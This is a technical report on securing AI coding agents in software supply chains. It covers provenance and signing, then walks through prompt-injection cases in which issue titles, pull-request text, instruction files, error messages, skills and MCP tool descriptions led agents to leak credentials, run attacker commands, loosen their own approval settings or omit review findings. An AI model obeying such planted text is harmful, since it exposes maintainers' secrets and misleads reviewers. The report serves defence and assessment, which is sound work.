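Trusted publishing uses the same kind of identity token to control who may upload a package. PyPI introduced it in 2023 and npm in 2025. A maintainer tells the registry which repository and workflow may publish a package. When that workflow runs, it presents its identity token, and the registry lets it upload for a short time. The project no longer needs a permanent token that somebody could steal from a laptop or find in an old log.

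The benefit of trusted publishing disappears if the registry still accepts an old token, as npm did when somebody used one to publish cline 2.3.0. Trusted publishing also depends on the security of everything that runs in the chosen workflow. An attacker who can change the workflow file, or slip code into a dependency it loads, can publish under the project's real identity. An assessor should list everything that runs in the publishing job and look especially for an AI agent that reads text from outsiders.

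### Provenance and the build system

A signature links a package to an identity, while a provenance attestation also describes how the package was built. The usual format comes from in-toto, an open framework for recording the steps of a supply chain. An in-toto attestation has a subject, which identifies the package by its hash, and a predicate, which contains a claim about it. In SLSA provenance, the predicate lists the build service, the source repository and commit, and the build settings. Other predicates can hold test results or a bill of materials, which lists a product's components.

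To use the attestation, a program checks its signature, confirms that the hash in it matches the package, and compares the repository and build service it lists with the expected ones. A package that an attacker built on a laptop would fail the last comparison even if the attacker had signed it properly.

How far to believe the attestation depends on who wrote it and whether the build could interfere. SLSA grades this with build levels:

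| Build level | What it requires | What an attacker can still do |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | Nothing | Replace the package without leaving any conflict with a build record |
| L1 | The maker supplies provenance that describes the build | Write false provenance, since nobody has to sign it |
| L2 | A hosted build service generates and signs the provenance | Interfere from inside a build, for example by reaching the signing key |
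| L3 | The service also isolates builds from each other and keeps signing keys away from the project's own build steps | Corrupt the source, a dependency or the build service itself |

Isolation at L3 includes the cache, so one build must not be able to plant false entries that another build will load. The route from Cline's triage agent to its release workflow required planting such entries.

Open VSX once had a related flaw in its publishing process. It builds some extensions automatically and publishes them with a privileged token, and an extension's code could access that token during the build. The Eclipse Foundation's *Eclipse Open VSX Registry Security Advisory* explains that, to exploit this, an attacker would have had to take over an accepted extension, or get a new one accepted and add malicious code in a later version. Anything the attacker then published with the token would have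 appeared to come from the privileged user, but the attacker could not have overwritten versions that were already public. The registry's developers fixed the flaw by running each build in a sandbox, a closed environment with restricted access.

In the May 2026 attack on Nx Console, an editor extension for the build tool Nx, the attackers' payload could use stolen publishing tokens to publish packages with valid provenance. In general, malware can do this when it runs inside a pipeline job that is allowed to request identity tokens, because it can then go through the same Sigstore steps as the real publisher. A check for valid provenance alone would accept the resulting attestation.

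The attestation may be accurate even though the package contains malware, as with a release tampered with inside Cline's nightly workflow. To find the malware, someone would have to compare the package with what the commit named in the attestation should produce.

In-toto can check whether a release was produced by the steps the project's owners approved. The owners sign a layout that lists the expected steps, who may carry out each one, and which files should pass from one to the next. Whoever performs a step signs a record containing the hashes of its input and output files. If the release contains a file that no authorized step produced, the check fails.

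A compromised build machine can produce altered software while correctly recording the source it was given. In the SolarWinds attack, malware on the build server briefly replaced one of Orion's source files when the server compiled the program. SolarWinds then signed the result with its genuine certificate. A provenance record from that server could have correctly named the repository, commit and machine even though the software had been altered.

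The best defence against a corrupted build machine is to build the same source on a second, independent machine and compare hashes. An in-toto layout can require the hashes to match. This comparison works only for reproducible builds, which always turn the same source into the same file, and many projects first have to remove timestamps and other small differences. The two machines may also share a corrupted compiler. In 1984 the computer scientist Ken Thompson described a compiler that would insert a backdoor into other programs, and into new copies of itself, without any trace in the source. Independent rebuilding is still much stronger evidence than a single signature, because an attacker has to corrupt both builds in the same way.

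### Tools beside the AI component

An AI component can pass all these checks while an attacker controls a program next to it. Thoughtworks' *Attackers are targeting the AI tools that produce our software* cites research by Wiz on TeamPCP, a group that compromised the security scanner Trivy and the model gateway LiteLLM. In each case, the attackers used stolen credentials within hours and then explored the victims' cloud environments.

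Trivy searches software for known vulnerabilities, and teams commonly run it in their pipelines. Depending on how a team sets up the job, a malicious version of Trivy could read the source code and any credentials available to the job. A team may therefore expose its release process by adding a tool meant to protect it. If a coding agent runs in the same job, an attacker could also change the files the agent reads or steal the agent's key, without altering the agent itself.

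LiteLLM is a gateway that passes requests from coding tools to language model providers and tracks their cost. It therefore normally handles the source code in prompts and holds keys to several providers. Whoever controls the gateway could copy that code or alter a model's reply on its way back. The coding tool might then receive a command that the model never asked it to run. Neither hashing the coding tool nor checking with the provider would reveal the problem, because the tool is unaltered and the model answered correctly.

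Conventional checks work on Trivy and LiteLLM because both are ordinary software, but an assessment limited to the AI component might never apply them. The assessment should cover every program that shares the component's machine, credentials or traffic, including outside services. The attack on the Claude Code extension began with a key held by Fireworks AI, a company with many other customers that supplied no part of the extension. UNN's *Nvidia-backed startup Fireworks AI hacked for the second time in several weeks*, citing Bloomberg, dates a breach at the company's cloud provider to 24 October, five days before the altered extension appeared.

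These attacks are also fast, and if attackers use stolen credentials within hours, checking the installation a week later will not undo the damage. The team has to replace every credential that the malicious program could have read, even after restoring a clean version. Cursor gave its affected users the same advice and warned that uninstalling the extension might leave the malware's scripts running.

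### Model files that run code, and signatures for weights

A team that runs an open-weights model also has to check the model files, because some formats can execute code as soon as a program opens them. The best known is pickle, a Python format that stores an object as a series of instructions for rebuilding it. Those instructions can call other functions, so an attacker can include an instruction that runs a command on the machine.

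PyTorch, a widely used library for building models, has long used pickle for its saved files. Since version 2.6, released in January 2025, it loads only numerical data and a few approved types of object by default. Earlier versions offered the same restriction as an option, but a flaw allowed a malicious file to run code even with the option on. An assessor therefore needs to know both the library's version and its settings.

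Loading a safetensors file does not execute code from it, because the file contains only a description of the model's arrays and the numbers in them. However, a model's download folder may also contain Python files, which some loading programs run if the user permits it, and the safetensors format does not protect against malicious code in those files.

Scanners can search pickle files for dangerous calls, but they can miss some. In February 2025, the security company ReversingLabs reported two malicious models on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, that the site's scanner had not flagged. The files were deliberately broken. Python ran the malicious instructions at the beginning before it reached the damaged part and stopped, but the scanner failed on the damage and gave no warning.

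Signing works for models much as it does for packages. The Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, released version 1.0 of its model-signing tool in April 2025. The tool hashes every file in the model's folder, lists the hashes in a manifest and signs the manifest with Sigstore or a conventional key. To verify the model, the user's software hashes the files again and compares the results with the manifest. The manifest should include the small files as well as the weights. For example, the chat template determines how instructions and conversation are marked in the model's input, and changing it can alter the model's behaviour even if the weights stay the same.

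The original maker's signature no longer matches once someone converts a model's weights, because the converted file has a different hash. Teams often use quantized models, which store each number less precisely to save memory, and people other than the original maker produce many of them. The person who converted the model can sign the new file and attest which original it came from, but the user then has to trust that person too. Users also have to trust the source of any adapter, a small set of additional weights that changes how a model behaves, because the original weights can pass every check even when the adapter comes from a stranger.

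Rebuilding is the strongest check for ordinary software, but it is rarely possible for a large model. Repeating the training would cost as much as the original run, and small differences in the order of calculations usually lead to different weights. Outsiders also seldom have the training data. They can verify that the maker signed a file, but they have to rely on the maker's account of how the model was trained and whether anyone interfered. A valid signature does not rule out a backdoor planted during training.

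An authentic model may also behave badly without any backdoor, as Claude did in Khan's test of Cline's triage workflow.

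## Hostile instructions in the material an AI component reads

Khan tested a copy of Cline's triage workflow without changing the harness or the model, and a single issue title made Claude install a stranger's package. Prompt injection like this works because the model's instructions and the material it works on share one context window.

The model receives everything in its context window as one sequence of tokens, numbers that each stand for a short piece of text. Special markers show, for example, where a user's turn begins. Training leads the model to give some parts more authority than others, but every token goes through the same calculations and can affect what the model writes next.

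An operating system can mark a region of memory as data, and if a program tries to run something stored there, the processor raises an error, whatever the bytes contain. A language model has no such mechanism. A label marking text as data is just more input to the model, and persuasive text can outweigh it.

Keeping outside text away from whatever interprets commands dependably prevents older kinds of injection. Daelman's *PromptPwnd* describes a Google workflow that used this fix and was still open to attack. The workflow stored the title and body of each issue in environment variables, which a shell can handle without running their contents as commands. It then placed the same values in a model's prompt, where the precaution had no effect.

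In *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, Chu (2026) reviews 116 papers and traces every attack on tool use in them to one cause, "principal trust inversion", in which the model gives a stranger's text the same authority as instructions from the people it works for. Chu was the only person who classified the papers, so the uniform result may partly reflect the classification scheme, but the cause does fit the cases below.

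### Who can write at each trust level

Vendors generally train their models to give the system prompt the most authority, the user's request less, and tool output the least. An instruction file ranks somewhere between the system prompt and tool output, depending on how the harness presents it. In a public repository, the level of authority a text is given doesn't reliably show who wrote it.

| Trust level | What it contains | Who can write to it in a public repository |
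|---|---|---|
| System prompt | The vendor's standing rules for the agent | The vendor, and maintainers if the harness lets them add to it |
| Instruction file | The project's guidance for agents | Maintainers, and any contributor if the pipeline loads the file from a proposed change |
| User turn | The task, which in a pipeline comes from the workflow file | Maintainers, and anyone whose text the workflow copies into the prompt |
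| Tool output | Issues, comments, source files, web pages, error messages | Practically anyone with an account, and the authors of outside packages and websites |

An issue title becomes part of the user turn if the workflow copies it into the prompt, and tool output if the agent fetches the issue itself. Fetching added little protection in Daelman's tests of Anthropic's Claude Code Action. An outsider who could start the agent could almost always make it leak a privileged token, even if Claude had gathered the outsider's text with its own tools.

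Projects can also restrict who may start the agent. By default, the actions for Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex run only for users with write access to the repository, though each has a setting that allows all users. The restriction applies only to the person who starts a run, so the model may still read text written by someone without write access. Several of the attacks below exploit this.

### Issues, pull requests and comments

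Daelman works for the security company Aikido, which disclosed PromptPwnd in December 2025. The target was the repository of Google's Gemini CLI, where an agent sorted new issues. The agent had keys to Google's model service and cloud, and a GitHub token that could write to the repository. Its few tools looked harmless, since they only let it print text and view, edit or comment on issues.

Daelman's test issue described a broken login button and then included text disguised as an addition to GEMINI.md, the instruction file that Gemini CLI loads. The agent followed the text's instruction to write its keys into the body of the issue, where anyone could have read them in a public repository. Aikido ran the test on a private copy of the repository with test credentials. Google fixed the workflow within four days of the report.

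A short list of permitted tools therefore protects less than it appears to, because an agent that can read a secret and write to a public page can leak the secret even if it cannot run arbitrary commands.

In April 2026, the researcher Aonan Guan and two colleagues from Johns Hopkins University showed that one attack, which Guan calls Comment and Control, worked on AI agents from three vendors. SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection* describes the attack. Instructions in a pull request's title made Anthropic's Claude Code Security Review run commands and publish credentials as if they were a security finding. Comments on an issue made Google's Gemini CLI Action reveal a key. For GitHub's Copilot agent, the researchers hid the instructions in an issue, inside an HTML comment that people viewing the page do not see. Somebody on the project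 had to assign the issue to Copilot before the agent would start, whereas the other two agents started automatically.

All three vendors confirmed the findings, but their fixes were narrow. Anthropic rated the problem critical, paid a $100 bounty and blocked one tool the attack had used. Google added warnings to the system prompt, and GitHub classified the weakness as a known limitation of the architecture. Guan objects that the agents kept the broad access that made the attack worthwhile. He thinks a reworded attack would still work against Anthropic's agent, though he did not attempt a full bypass after the fix.

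RyotaK (2026) explains in *Poisoning Claude Code* that the Claude Code Action let any GitHub App, a type of automated account, start a run without checking the App's permissions. Anyone can create an App and use it to open issues on public repositories, even where it isn't installed. An outsider could therefore start an agent that the maintainers had reserved for people with write access.

RyotaK's issue text imitated an error message. The agent, apparently treating the message as a real failure to read the issue, followed the suggested remedy and copied the settings of its own process into the issue. These settings included credentials that an attacker could exchange for a token with write access to the repository. The action's own source repository used a similar workflow, so an attacker could have altered the action and reached every project that ran the altered version.

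He reported this route to Anthropic on 12 January 2026, and the company closed it four days later by admitting only human users. He then found another route that needed no App, because Anthropic's example workflow, which many projects had copied, admitted everybody. An outsider could obtain a token that allowed editing issues, wait for a maintainer to open an issue addressed to Claude, and change the issue's text before the agent read it. The agent would then receive the outsider's instructions in a run authorized by the maintainer.

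In response, Anthropic made the action ignore issues and comments edited after the run started. It also stopped publishing run summaries by default, removed secrets from the environment of the programs Claude Code starts, and restricted the command that agents use to read issues. Fixes and new bypasses continued until April.

The same boundary failed again in a later version, 1.0.185. CodeAnt AI's *How a Triage User Injects Into a Claude Code Action Write Run* reports that the action took its cut-off time from the wrong event, so text that a less privileged user added after a maintainer's authorization could still reach the privileged run. Anthropic rated the flaw high severity. Microsoft (2026) found another weakness, in the action's file-reading tool, which an attacker who influenced the agent might use to reach sensitive files on the runner.

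By June, RyotaK had reported around 50 ways to bypass Claude Code's permission system and run commands. He advises against letting outsiders start the agent, even with narrow permissions. That is a sensible default for an assessor too. If a project does allow this, the assessor should find out who could have changed each text between authorization and when the agent reads it.

### Files, error messages and setup steps

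Isbarov and colleagues planted instruction files in pull requests, but a hostile instruction file can also get past a maintainer's review. In March 2025 the security company Pillar Security showed this with rules files for Cursor and GitHub Copilot. It wrote the hostile instructions in Unicode characters that do not appear on screen, and the assistants added the attacker's script to the code they produced. Both vendors replied that users are responsible for reviewing what the assistant suggests. A user who opened the rules file would have seen nothing unusual, but a search for invisible characters would have found the instructions.

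Code comments are an even more ordinary channel, since an agent can hardly work on a file without reading them. In August 2025 the researcher Johann Rehberger disclosed that text in a source file could make GitHub Copilot change the editor's settings so that Copilot no longer asked for approval before running commands. This was possible because the agent could write to the file that defined its own permissions. Microsoft fixed the flaw the same month.

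*Clone This Repo and I Own Your Machine* (Hall and Engelbrecht, 2026), published in June, describes a demonstration by Mozilla's 0DIN team that combined setup notes with an error message. A developer gives Claude Code a link to a repository and asks it to get the project running. The agent installs the listed requirements and tries to start the program, which stops with an error message giving the command needed to initialise it. The agent runs that command, which starts a setup script. The script looks up a text record in the domain name system, the internet's directory of addresses, and executes whatever the record contains. In the demonstration, the record gave the attackers control of a shell on the developer's machine.

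The repository never contained the final command, which the attacker could replace at any time without touching the code. The script did contain an instruction to run text fetched from elsewhere, and a careful reader could have stopped there. Hall and Engelbrecht therefore go too far in concluding that no scanner or human reviewer would catch the attack, though many automatic scanners look for the usual download programs and could miss a directory lookup.

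This demonstration is also an unusual prompt injection because nothing in the text departs from the user's request. The developer wanted the project set up, and the agent followed the project's setup instructions. A hurried person might have done the same, but the agent works faster and leaves the developer with two lines of unremarkable terminal output. Hall and Engelbrecht report no response from Anthropic. They recommend that agents display everything a setup command will run, including the scripts it calls and anything those scripts fetch.

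### What attackers have used

All of these cases are demonstrations by researchers. They show that the weaknesses were real, including some in the vendors' own repositories, but not that criminals used the method. Aikido's count of at least five affected Fortune 500 companies refers to companies with vulnerable workflows, not known victims.

The Cline incident is the clearest sign that attackers have used hostile instructions in a pipeline, although the evidence that the triage agent caused the theft is circumstantial. RyotaK says that attackers had exploited variants of the misconfigurations before he published, and his timeline lists Cline. *Claude Code Action Hijack*, by Vazquez-Elsayed, also describes an automated bot called HackerBot-Claw, which probed similar weaknesses in projects belonging to Microsoft, Datadog and the Cloud Native Computing Foundation. He counts three incidents in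 six months, but one is RyotaK's own disclosure, and the bot's probes may not have led to break-ins. There is much more evidence of real attacks in the registries where developers download add-ons.

### Add-ons made of prose

A skill's instructions for the agent are written in ordinary language in a file called SKILL.md. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Skills in the Wild*, point out that these could include an instruction to summarize the user's SSH keys in the agent's reply, which would expose the keys without any suspicious code. They also construct an example of a documentation skill with a hidden comment instructing the agent to send the project's files to an outside server without mentioning it. A conventional malware scanner would find little in either case because it examines programs.

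An MCP server can also carry hostile instructions. It describes when the model should use each tool, and the harness puts these descriptions in the prompt. Chu gives the example of a malicious server whose tool descriptions contain hidden instructions to send out sensitive data. Such a description may reach the model before anyone has used the tool. An earlier study that Liu, Wang and colleagues cite found this kind of tool poisoning in 5.5% of the MCP servers it examined.

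Published estimates of the share of add-ons that are harmful range from a fraction of one percent to about a fifth, mostly because researchers have counted different things in different places.

Liu, Wang and colleagues collected skills from two community marketplaces in December 2025 and analysed 31,132 of them. They searched for 14 patterns with a rule-based scanner and a set of language classifiers, then had Claude 3.5 Sonnet judge the skills that either had flagged. They found at least one vulnerability in 26.1% of the skills, but this count includes dependencies without a fixed version and requests for more permissions than a skill needs, which usually result from carelessness. In 5.2% of skills, they found a pattern severe enough to consider a strong sign of malice.

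The researchers checked the method against 200 skills that two people had labelled by hand. It found 52 of the 63 vulnerable ones and raised eight false alarms, half of them about legitimate security tools. These are decent results for finding dangerous patterns, but they acknowledge that the method cannot reliably tell an attack from a mistake.

In a follow-up study, *Do Not Mention This to the User* (first titled *Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild*), Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) started with 98,380 skills in the same two marketplaces in January 2026 and used pattern matching and a language model to narrow these to 4,287 candidates. They ran each candidate in an isolated container stocked with fake credentials and recorded its network connections and file access. Of the candidates, 762 did something suspicious, and two reviewers independently confirmed 157 as malicious, or 0.16% of all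 the skills. The registries removed all 157.

The real share is higher, because each run lasted at most a minute. When the researchers reviewed 413 of the unconfirmed candidates, 1.9% were attacks that needed several sessions to unfold, which suggests roughly 80 more among all the unconfirmed candidates. Another 93.2% contained dormant triggers that the test had not set off. Some of these may be harmless, but the number of attacks could be much larger. The researchers also never ran the 94,093 skills that matched no pattern.

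The 157 confirmed malicious skills contained 632 flaws, of which 84.2% were in SKILL.md and 8.5% in program files. Although most flaws were in the instructions, only about a third were of the kinds that Liu, Chen and colleagues class as instruction-level, such as overriding the user's instructions or discouraging warnings. Much of the rest was conventional malware behaviour written into the instructions, such as a setup step that downloads and runs a script. In 110 skills the main method was to run remote code, usually to steal data, while 16 mainly tried to take control of the agent through instructions. A single actor who imitated well-known brands was responsible for more than half of the malicious skills.

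The share of skills that are malicious depends heavily on the registry. *SKILLLITE* (2026), a paper on how to audit skills, cites a Cisco report that one campaign, ClawHavoc, had planted over 800 malicious skills in ClawHub, roughly 20% of that registry. *MalSkillBench* (2026) examined 703 malicious skills from ClawHub and found that 607 used the same trick, presenting a harmless-looking task that first requires the user or agent to install a fake prerequisite. A few large campaigns can therefore dominate a registry's figures, so the share measured in one registry is a poor estimate of the share in another.

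*Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* (2026) found a similar pattern in 82 skills that hid a harmful purpose behind a plausible one. Most either installed malware (34 skills) or stole credentials. A few registered the agent with an attacker's control server or intercepted every message from the user.

Scanners give uneven protection. *MalSkillBench* supplements collected malicious skills with generated ones to cover attacks that are still rare. On this set, Skill Security Scan caught only 8.7% of the malicious skills. SkillScan-Security caught 84%, but more than four in ten of its alarms were false. Liu, Wang and colleagues used a rule-based scanner also called Skill Security Scan, and reported that static patterns alone found 91.2% of the vulnerable skills in their own test set. Their test counted vulnerable skills rather than malicious ones, but the gap between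 8.7% and 91.2% is still a reason for caution about results that a scanner's makers report on their own data.

In *Scanning the Harness*, Kapner, Soceanu and colleagues (2026) scanned 3,171 public repositories of projects that use add-ons. Of these, 2,660 were assembled agent setups and the rest were collections of skills. They looked for declarations that would make an attack easier or more damaging, not for malice. In 15.4% of the setups, they found a broad permission to run commands or tools without asking, or an MCP package without a fixed version. Among the setups that used MCP, 24.5% left a package version open, so the next installation might bring in different code and tool descriptions from those the team had reviewed.

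| Study | What it scanned | What a case had to show to count | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu, Wang and colleagues | 31,132 skills | A risky pattern that a language model confirmed | 26.1% |
| Liu, Chen and colleagues | 98,380 skills | Suspicious behaviour when run, and two reviewers' agreement that it was malicious | 0.16% |
| Kapner and colleagues | 2,660 agent setups | An open MCP package version or a broad permission | 15.4% |

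Kapner and colleagues also withdrew 62 findings because two of their checks shared a mistake. Their scanner had flagged broad permission to use a file-search command, because that command can start other programs, and a separately written program confirmed the findings. Only the documentation showed that Claude Code does not automatically approve this use. The researchers did not test what the remaining settings allow in practice. Their sample also over-represents projects that advertise their agent tooling and leaves out repositories that contain only instruction files.

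### Training, marking and separation

One defense against prompt injection is to train the model to resist it. In 2024, OpenAI researchers described an instruction hierarchy, in which training examples teach the model to ignore lower-ranking text that conflicts with higher-ranking instructions. Other developers use similar methods, and newer models resist some attacks that worked on older ones, as GPT-5.4 did in tests by Isbarov and colleagues.

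Such training makes an attack less likely to work, but a differently worded attack may still work. An attacker can often test many versions privately on the same model before opening an issue. eWeek's *Clean GitHub Repo Attack Exposes AI Coding Agent Risk* (2026) cites a review of 78 studies, which found that attacks adapted to a particular defence could get past many published defences. The hierarchy also helps only when the texts conflict. In the 0DIN demonstration they agreed, and a model that refused to follow setup notes would be of little use for setting up projects.

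Marking outside text helps the model distinguish instructions from data. The harness can enclose the text in randomly chosen delimiters, which an attacker cannot guess, or insert a special character between its words. Microsoft researchers proposed several such methods in 2024 under the name spotlighting. The warnings Google added for the Gemini agent work similarly, since they also rely on the model to act on a label. Marking adds little overhead and works with an existing model. But the harness has to identify which text is untrusted, and it fails to do so when it loads a contributor's instruction file as the project's own guidance or receives a prompt that already contains an issue title.

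The most ambitious defense prevents the model that reads outside text from deciding what actions to take. In CaMeL, published by Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich researchers in 2025, one model sees only the user's request and writes a plan as a small program. Another model, which has no tools, reads the untrusted material and returns values for the plan to use. An ordinary program carries out the plan, tracks where each value came from, and checks that origin against fixed rules before calling a tool. Text in an issue therefore can't add steps to the plan, although it can still change the values the plan uses.

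Fixing an agent's plan before it reads untrusted material suits narrow tasks. An agent that labels issues can follow three steps: read the issue, choose one of five labels, and apply it. At worst, a hostile issue gets the wrong label. Repairing a program is harder to plan in advance because the agent has to read the error messages before it knows what to do. If those messages can shape the plan, hostile text in them can again redirect the agent, but without that flexibility the agent can't do much of the work developers want from it.

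Separation also does not protect an agent from false information. A reviewing agent with a fixed plan and no dangerous tools still has to decide whether a change is safe, and the change's author can influence that decision through comments or a forged record of earlier tool calls. The agent can then follow every step its user approved and still return the verdict the attacker wanted.

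## Testing a component with live attacks

Whether a hostile pull request succeeds depends on the model, the harness and the machine they run on, so a vendor's description of its defences isn't enough to tell whether an attack would work on a particular project. Isbarov and colleagues built GitInject to test all three together with real attacks on GitHub, using only repositories they own.

For each run, GitInject creates a temporary public repository and adds source files, the AI workflow under test and the secrets it needs. It then opens a pull request or issue containing the attack, and GitHub starts the workflow as it would for any contribution. When the workflow finishes, GitInject records the outcome and deletes the repository.

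It determines most outcomes by checking the repository, for example by looking for a comment that contains a stolen token. Hostile text cannot influence this check. An attack that makes a reviewer overlook a flaw leaves no such trace, so another model, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, judges those reviews against set criteria. The researchers also checked each of its verdicts.

The researchers tried eleven attacks on five workflows, which ran agents from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Cline. Four of the workflows were unmodified published examples. The researchers changed the fifth, Google's, to use a trigger that gives the workflow access to the project's secrets even when an outsider starts it. Google documents this option with a security warning. The researchers stole the key to Google's model service, but that result applies only to projects that use the same trigger.

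Not every attack fits every workflow. The researchers tried 23 combinations, running each attack five times against each model. Fifteen combinations succeeded with at least one model, and every provider was vulnerable to at least one attack that the researchers rated high severity. On GitHub, the five runs always gave the same result.

Attempts to steal credentials worked in 5 of 10 combinations, attempts to manipulate a review in 5 of 6, and attempts to list the owner's private repositories in 1 of 3. The one success in listing repositories was against Cline's workflow running on GPT-4o mini, an old, small model, so it is weak evidence about how Cline would fare with a current model.

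The simplest attack worked in all four combinations. It fills the pull request's description with 65,536 characters, the most GitHub allows, to run up the owner's bill for the model. One such pull request cost $1.11 when the model complied and $0.32 when it refused. A hundred of these pull requests would be a nuisance to a company but could matter to a volunteer project.

### The same instruction in two places

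GitInject's most useful comparison keeps the model, workflow and hostile instruction the same and changes only where the instruction appears. It is either in the text of the pull request or in an instruction file that the pull request adds. The harness loads the instruction file at a higher trust level than the text.

Apart from the attack on the owner's bill, six of the nine models resisted everything the researchers put in the text of a pull request or issue. Seven of the nine followed both instructions placed in an instruction file. Those seven models allow 14 direct comparisons between the two routes. In ten, the attack succeeded through the file but failed through the pull-request text. In the other four, it succeeded through both.

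The difference was clearest in the theft of Google's key. All three Gemini models followed the instruction in every run when it was in the instruction file, but ignored it in every run when it was in the pull-request text.

Only GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 resisted the instruction files. They were the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models the researchers tested, but Google's newest, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, followed both instructions. A team therefore can't count on the next model to solve the problem. Two attacks per model are also too few to call either resistant model safe, since a differently written file might work.

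In a small follow-up with Claude Sonnet 4.5, rewording the attacks did not change whether they worked. The researchers had another model write ten paraphrases of each of two attacks. All twenty worked in an instruction file, and none worked in the pull-request text.

They also repeated two of the Claude Code attacks on GitLab and Hugging Face, where instruction files again worked in every run. Attacks through pull-request text failed on GitLab, as they had on GitHub, but on Hugging Face they leaked a token in all five runs and manipulated the review in one. The researchers suspect that the Hugging Face agent gives pull-request text the same authority as instruction files, but they did not test this. An agent that resists an attack on one platform may not resist it on another.

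### Manipulating a review

The test of manipulated reviews uses a pull request that adds a security check to a web application. The check compares a secret token with the one a visitor submits, and the comparison can take longer when more of the submitted token is correct. An attacker could therefore work out the token by measuring response times. A comment in the code claims that the comparison prevents this attack.

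In the manipulated version, the pull request also contained an instruction file that excluded such comparisons from the review. Claude's reviewer wrote that the token comparison was handled properly and raised only points unrelated to security. In the control, which had the same code but no instruction file, Claude reported the flaw.

Without that control, the missed flaw would prove little, because AI reviewers also miss flaws when nobody is manipulating them. Comparing the two results shows that the file caused the miss. This attack is hard to notice in practice because the agent runs no suspicious command and leaks nothing, and the maintainer receives an ordinary review with one finding missing.

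### What simulators leave out

Many tests of AI agents use a simulator, which returns invented results when the model issues a command or calls a tool. Simulators are cheaper than live runs and can't do any damage. Isbarov and colleagues compared three simulators, AgentDojo, InjecAgent and ToolEmu, with GitInject on 69 attack channels. Each channel combines one attack task, one model and one job from the user. In live runs, 14 channels succeeded and 55 failed.

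AgentDojo missed 10 of the 14 successful attacks and wrongly flagged 8 of the 55 that failed. InjecAgent and ToolEmu missed all 14 and raised no false alarms, yet they agreed with the live results on more channels (79.7%) than AgentDojo did (73.9%). Overall agreement is a poor way to judge a security test, because a program that labeled every attack harmless without running anything would also have scored 79.7%.

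The simulators missed these attacks because they do not reproduce the files, credentials and settings present on a real runner during a job. For example, GitHub's standard step for copying a project to the runner also saves the repository token in a file there. If hostile text causes the agent to run a command that reads that file, a live runner returns the token. The simulated runner has no such file, so the command returns nothing and the simulator records a failed attack, even though the model followed the attacker's instructions.

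The false alarms occurred because AgentDojo lacks restrictions that a live runner may have, such as hiding a credential from the agent's commands or blocking connections to outside servers. AgentDojo therefore counted some attacks as successful that could not have worked on a live runner.

Live testing also exposed a mistake by the researchers' attack generator, Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model had proposed hiding instructions in the error message of a failing test, so that an agent repairing the build would attach a release's version tag to unreviewed code. The attack worked in all five runs from the repository owner's account. When the researchers repeated it from an outsider's account, the workflow never started, because it checks a field that GitHub leaves empty in that case. If they had tested only from the owner's account, they would have reported a serious vulnerability that outsiders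 could not exploit.

The miss rates overstate how bad simulators are in general. The 69 channels come from only ten tasks, six of which require something that exists only on a real runner. As Isbarov and colleagues acknowledge, none of the three simulators was designed for CI/CD pipelines, and one that included the missing files would do better. Before trusting a simulator's result, assessors should check that the simulator contains the credential or setting the attack depends on.

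### What the defences cost

Isbarov and colleagues also tested several defences against nine of the attacks, all delivered by pull request. To measure each defence's drawbacks, they ran five ordinary review tasks, such as finding vulnerable code or spotting outdated documentation.

| Defence | Review tasks still completed | Attacks that still worked | What got through |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 of 5 | 9 of 9 | Everything |
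| Keep the repository token off the runner's disk | 5 of 5 | 6 of 9 | Manipulated reviews, theft of Google's key, inflated bills |
| Restrict the agent's tools | 4 of 5 | 5 of 9 | Manipulated reviews, inflated bills |
| Remove Markdown files before the review | 4 of 5 | 3 of 9 | Attacks in the pull-request text |
| Run only for trusted authors | 4 of 5 | 0 of 9 | None of the nine |
| Let the agent advise but not merge | 4 of 5 | 9 of 9 | Everything, though the agent can't merge by itself |
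| The first three defences together | 4 of 5 | 2 of 9 | One manipulated review, inflated bills |
| Those three, and trusted authors only | 3 of 5 | 0 of 9 | None of the nine |

Keeping the token off the disk was the only defence that had no drawbacks, and it takes one line in the workflow file. The researchers recommend it for every project, with or without an AI agent. Restricting the agent's tools stopped the remaining thefts but not the manipulated reviews, because an agent can leave out a finding without using any tools.

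Removing Markdown files works because the tested instruction files are in that format, but it also hides legitimate documentation changes from the reviewer. Gemini CLI can load custom commands from another type of file, which the researchers did not test, so removing only Markdown files may not stop attacks that use that type.

Running the agent only for trusted authors stopped all nine attacks because all nine came from outsiders. But the project then loses automatic review of the contributions its maintainers know least about. This restriction would also not stop an attack from a hostile instruction file that a maintainer had already merged.

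The table is better evidence of which attacks a defence stops than of how much it reduces usefulness, because there were only five review tasks and the difference between completing 4 and 3 is a single task. The researchers recommend using the first three defences together for projects that accept outside contributions. Even with all three, an outsider can still mislead the reviewer through the pull request's text, at least with the weaker models.

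### Other tests and their conditions

Attacks on a developer's own machine have succeeded much more often. In *Your AI, My Shell*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested the editors Cursor and GitHub Copilot with a framework called AIShellJack. They placed hostile instructions in coding rule files, which developers often copy from public collections, then gave the editor a normal programming task. Their 314 instructions covered 70 techniques from MITRE ATT&CK, a catalogue of methods that real attackers use. Depending on the setup, the editors carried out 41% to 84% of the attacks.

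The editors in this test had permission to run commands without asking, and the researchers had removed words such as "steal" that might have led the models to recognize the attack. An attack counted as successful if the editor ran the unauthorized command, even when that command only collected information about the machine. *How Agentic AI Coding Assistants Become the Attacker's Shell* (2026), a later article on the same framework, reports similar rates for TypeScript and Python projects. The models included Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, both from 2025. The 84% figure therefore applies to unattended editors of that period, and newer models may do considerably better.

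*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition that produced far lower success rates. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 succeeded. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the coding scenarios, it was 2.51% across all models.

The rules helped participants by showing them the whole conversation up to the point of attack and telling them exactly which action they had to cause, which an outsider normally wouldn't know. They also made attacks harder by letting participants control only one piece of text, giving the agent only one turn, and, in nearly all scenarios, requiring the agent's final answer to hide what had happened. Most of the models ran with their reasoning mode switched off.

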